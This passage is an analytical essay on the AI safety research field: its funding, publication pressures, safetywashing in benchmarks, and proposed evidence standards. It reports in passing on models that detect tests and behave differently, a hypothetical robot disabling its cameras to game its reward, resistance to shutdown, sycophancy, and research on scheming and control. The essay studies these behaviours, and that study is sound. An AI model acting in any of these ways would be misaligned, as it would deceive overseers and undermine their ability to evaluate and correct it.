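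That objection applies to the style of reasoning as much as to the cause. Anyone who gives to one hospital rather than another also chooses whom to help, usually without writing down the numbers. The point about power is stronger. If a few thousand employees of one company can decide how society prepares for AI, it matters a good deal whether they are right, and the public cannot vote them out.

The critics have a case when AI safety funding is compared with other philanthropy on AI. In October 2025 ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on jobs, education, democracy and culture. That is about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient alone expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. But the comparison leaves out much of the work on present harms, because courts, privacy regulators and labour inspectors deal with many of them at public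 expense. No comparable network of public bodies exists for loss of control.

It is also hard to show that one cause has taken money from the other. Hoes and Gilardi found no such trade-off in people's worries in their survey experiments, but they did not test budgets. Coefficient's grants for AI safety and for global health have risen together. The clearest loss for work on present harms in this period is the British institute's decision to leave bias to others, a change ministers made citing security and crime rather than extinction.

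Influence over public debate may be a better reason for concern than the totals. In *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) reported in October that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of AI. Ten million dollars is less than a hundredth of Coefficient's budget for the year, but it could pay about 100 reporters $100,000 each. Even if their stories are accurate and independent, readers who learn who paid for them will have a reason to discount them, and sceptics who already suspect that the alarm comes from one small community will have some new evidence.

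## How does outside scepticism affect what safety researchers publish and get credit for?

Scepticism has probably pushed safety researchers towards problems they can describe without mentioning extinction and test on today's systems. This helped them win a regular place at the main machine-learning conferences. But few published papers deal with some of the dangers that worry people most, and it has become easier to present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety.

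### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, recast AI risk as five engineering problems. It defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and gave examples that a student can reproduce in a simulation. An imaginary office-cleaning robot might switch off its own cameras if its designers reward it for seeing no mess, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket if it learns by trial and error.

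"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) explains why it doesn't focus on the "extreme scenarios" that had dominated public discussion, such as a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal. Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to speculative debates that lack precision. They cited critics who had made that complaint, so outside scepticism did influence the paper. The paper mentions a machine's reason to resist being switched off, which is central to the argument for extinction, in a parenthesis in a list of ways to limit side effects. Amodei now warns of catastrophe, but this doesn't show that he was hiding such a fear in 2016, when AI was far weaker.

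People who feared superintelligence still recognised their worry in the paper's cleaning robot, while everyone else could read it as a paper about robots. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark in a field it defines by the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence.

By 2020 the new vocabulary had largely replaced the old one. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested four reasons. First, computer scientists were not used to writing about the harm their work might do. Second, many people had first met the idea in science fiction, and sensational news reports put academics off. Third, the problem affects so many people, living and future, that one researcher can hardly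 take it on. Fourth, most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, which are easier to explain. Only the first two reasons have much to do with what other academics would accept.

Critch and Krueger discussed 29 research directions and how each might help prevent extinction, but said they were not trying to show that an AI catastrophe was likely.

### The growth of safety papers

Safety research grew from 0.3 percent of accepted papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, or from nine papers to 999. These figures come from a 2026 count in which a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and put each into one of four groups: safety, which meant misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced systems; truthfulness and reliability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.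 The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, but safety's share has been similar at all three conferences.

The model then sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 subfields. These are the four largest and two of the smallest:

| Subfield | Papers since 2019 | What researchers study |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | How a model works inside |
| Alignment training | 457 | How to train a model to behave as intended |
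| Adversarial robustness | 298 | How to resist inputs designed to fool a model |
| Red-teaming | 286 | How to find weaknesses by attacking a model |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Whether models hide what they are doing |
| Control | 9 | How to prevent harm even if a model's goals are wrong |

Less than 2 percent of the safety papers are about scheming or control, the two subfields closest to the fear of losing control of AI. The true amount of work is larger, because researchers in these areas often publish on forums or as preprints, which the count excluded. Some interpretability research also aims to prevent loss of control.

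A larger share of safety papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean more work on extinction. A method that stops a chatbot from giving rude answers and a method meant for a future superintelligence could both count as alignment training. The people who ran the count wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this badly and that people could disagree about it too. Some of the growth may also come from relabelling. If someone described their work as "robustness" in 2019 and the same kind of work as "safety" in 2026, a model given only the abstracts would be more likely to count the second paper. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

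Most of the new authors come from outside the old community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder on the counters' list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers they could check were. The counters estimate that they missed about a tenth of the links, but even allowing for that, more than 80 percent of the papers had none. In Transformer, Naomi Saphra of Harvard calls safety a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

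### What remains hard to publish

A hiring committee can compare two candidates' methods for catching a model that cheats by looking at their results on the same test, but it has mostly arguments to judge when a candidate studies how a superintelligence might behave.

An economics professor wrote online about trying to publish a paper, written with a colleague, on economic growth and the risk of extinction from AI. Conference audiences received it well, but journals rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. One journal, devoted to the study of the future, said the topic was outside its scope. Another journal eventually sent the paper out for review, and a reviewer objected that its probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support.

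The reviewer was right that nobody can measure these probabilities. But the paper's main result was that, in most circumstances, even a very small chance of extinction would justify spending more on prevention, so it didn't depend on an exact figure. The professor is not a neutral judge of the paper, and editors may have had other reasons to turn it down. Another researcher replied that about ten papers on similar subjects had passed peer review after many rejections, so such work seems difficult but not impossible to publish.

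There is little direct evidence on how often safety researchers leave extinction out of a paper to please reviewers, and nobody seems to have surveyed them about it. The closest evidence is *REAL ML* (2022), an interview study of how machine-learning researchers decide which limitations of their work to disclose. One participant had left out important potential harms "because societal impacts aren't mentioned in other ML research papers". Researchers seemed to make such omissions mainly to satisfy reviewers. Someone who finds it awkward to mention ordinary harms would presumably find it more awkward to mention extinction. However, the interviews took place before many prominent scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which may have made the subject easier to raise.

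Employers can have the same effect. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched draft papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. So when a lab's paper doesn't discuss catastrophe, an outsider can't tell whether its authors were worried about sceptical reviewers or their own company, or had nothing to say about it.

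Other safety researchers never tried to publish in the usual places. David Krueger wrote in 2023 that those outside universities tended to give him three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Fear of hostile reviewers was not among these reasons. The researchers' absence from the usual venues annoys some language-processing academics, who complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings, ignore the established literature and "reinvent" published methods. The newcomers then get credit on the forums for work that an academic did first.

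Some dangers would be hard to study even if every reviewer took them seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. A model might then get the best score on an honesty benchmark because it recognises the test. Critch and Krueger also pointed out that a safety technique could work on today's systems, giving people a false sense of security, and then fail on more powerful ones.

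### Safetywashing

When work labelled as safety research earns publications, grants and a good reputation, people have a reason to use the label loosely. "Safetywashing" means presenting ordinary capability work or publicity as progress on safety. The main attempt to measure how easily this could happen came from the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction risk from AI, so the criticism comes from people who take the danger seriously.

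Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether a model's score on a safety test mostly reflects how capable it is. They first gave 26 chat models 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the results on a common scale. They then combined each model's 12 results into one capability score:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. Ren and colleagues chose the weights that best captured the differences between the models, and the single score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

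The table gives some of the results. In every row, a higher score on the test is supposed to mean a safer model.

| Test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33% |
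| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at about 82 percent. Scores on around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability, so a company could raise them just by training a larger model. The last two rows show the opposite problem, where more capable models gave users more flattering answers and contained more knowledge about weapons.

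Safetywashing can happen by accident, as it can with tests of calibration, which measure whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always says it is 60 percent sure. Its calibration is perfect, and its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A second model is right 90 percent of the time but always says it is 80 percent sure. Its score is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.10. The second model scores better despite being worse calibrated, because the Brier score also rewards being right. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone was barely correlated with it.

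They blame three things: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their projects in terms that funders like. For example, they say Google DeepMind presented better results on part of a bias test as a sign of safety, although the test's creators had included that part only as a comparison. They want every new safety test to be published with its correlation with capability, and they want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve anyway.

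That advice relies heavily on the correlations, which come from only 26 models. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 40 percent, but with so few models, a measured correlation of 40 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly zero to 70 percent. The figures near 80 percent are more reliable. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero.

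A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's online summary, noted that more capable models are usually newer and that their developers may also have done more safety work on them. The correlation between safety and capability might therefore partly reflect real progress on safety. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't show a fixed link between the two, and called them a practical starting point.

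Some researchers also use these tests in a way that avoids the problem. For example, someone studying how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisor can keep the model the same and change only the method of supervision, so a better result can't come from a more capable model. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon such habits once a test becomes popular.

A larger study supports part of their conclusion. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results from 53 models on 56 tests and analysed 48 of them. They found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to tests of capability than to one another. In one item from a popular bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell.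 A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on this test was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias, yet companies often report no other bias result for a new model.

Desai and colleagues also found that tests with the same purpose often disagree about which models are safer. Safety may have several separate parts, so they don't treat this as proof that the tests are bad. In tests involving AI agents, for example, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found almost no relation between how rarely a model completed harmful tasks and how well it recognised harmless activity as harmless, although this result was unstable with fewer models. A company with a dozen tests to choose from can probably find one on which its new model has improved.

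### Who counts as a safety researcher?

Some researchers object that people worried about extinction have taken over the name "AI safety". *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that defining the field by existential risk excludes researchers who make AI safer for other reasons, gives the public the impression that safety is only about extreme scenarios, and may turn people who doubt those scenarios against safety measures in general.

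To show what else the field contains, they searched two large databases of published research in November 2023 for work on AI that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of almost 2,800 candidates and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest of the eight groups was about "noise and outliers", such as a system that misclassifies images because some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The smallest, undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

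This is good evidence that many people work on AI safety without any interest in extinction. It is weaker evidence about what most safety research is for, because the search method skewed the sample away from work on extinction. Searching for "robust" returns a lot of ordinary engineering, and the databases leave out most preprints and all forum posts, where people worried about extinction often publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the missing sources and say they don't want to diminish the study of existential risk.

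Their definition would give credit to more people but also make safetywashing easier. A classifier that handles distorted photographs better would count as a safety advance, yet Ren and colleagues found that scores on one well-known test of difficult photographs had a 98 percent correlation with ordinary accuracy. The 2026 conference count would probably have put much of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's largest group under reliability instead of safety. A narrower definition keeps the claims clearer but loses possible allies. For example, an engineer who makes warehouse robots safer around people may have useful experience but has little reason to attend a meeting about superintelligence.

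Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers in every discipline valued studies of people, such as interviews and experiments on how users react to AI, but technical researchers tended to value them less and worked across disciplines less often. One interviewee complained of colleagues' "obsession with a single metric". The sample mostly came from one conference, so it may not represent the whole field. Still, researchers who restated their subject as measurable problems to win over sceptics now seem to apply a similar standard to colleagues whose evidence is harder to measure.

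### Stricter rules for safety claims

Researchers could also try to earn credit by making their claims easier to check. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Its authors take scheming seriously and want better experimental controls. They worry that a small, tight-knit group is too ready to see signs of rogue behaviour, as the ape researchers were too ready to see sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim to learn signs, and at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. He changed his mind after studying videotapes, which showed that teachers had often made similar signs just before Nim did.

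In July 2026 Navaie, who had found no independent checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, proposed a code of eight principles for safety research. Researchers would register plans in advance, release code and data unless that would be dangerous, and report failures as well as successes. They would keep a list of what they don't know and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. They would also commission at least one independent team to try to disprove any major safety claim.

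Navaie asks more of safety researchers than of others because they often have to show that something will not happen. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a researcher needs it to pass about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, since a model that failed once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Aircraft designers use a target of once in a billion for catastrophic failures, which would take about three billion tests. Even that many tests would prove little if the model could detect that it was being tested. Navaie expects AI researchers to demand stronger evidence where a failure would do more damage, but not to meet the aviation standard.

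The code comes with a scoring scheme that gives a paper 0, 1 or 2 points for each principle. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between scorers was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that people can apply the scheme consistently, but not that high-scoring papers are more often right. Navaie doesn't claim that the code can certify an AI system as safe.

A team that adopts the code alone will publish later than its competitors and reveal more of its own mistakes, so Navaie wants conferences, funders and labs to adopt it too. They would also have to reward the people who do the checking. If a tenth of the safety papers accepted in 2026 had made major claims, the field would have needed about 100 hostile replications that year, but a researcher looking for a job would usually have done better to write a new paper than to do one of them.
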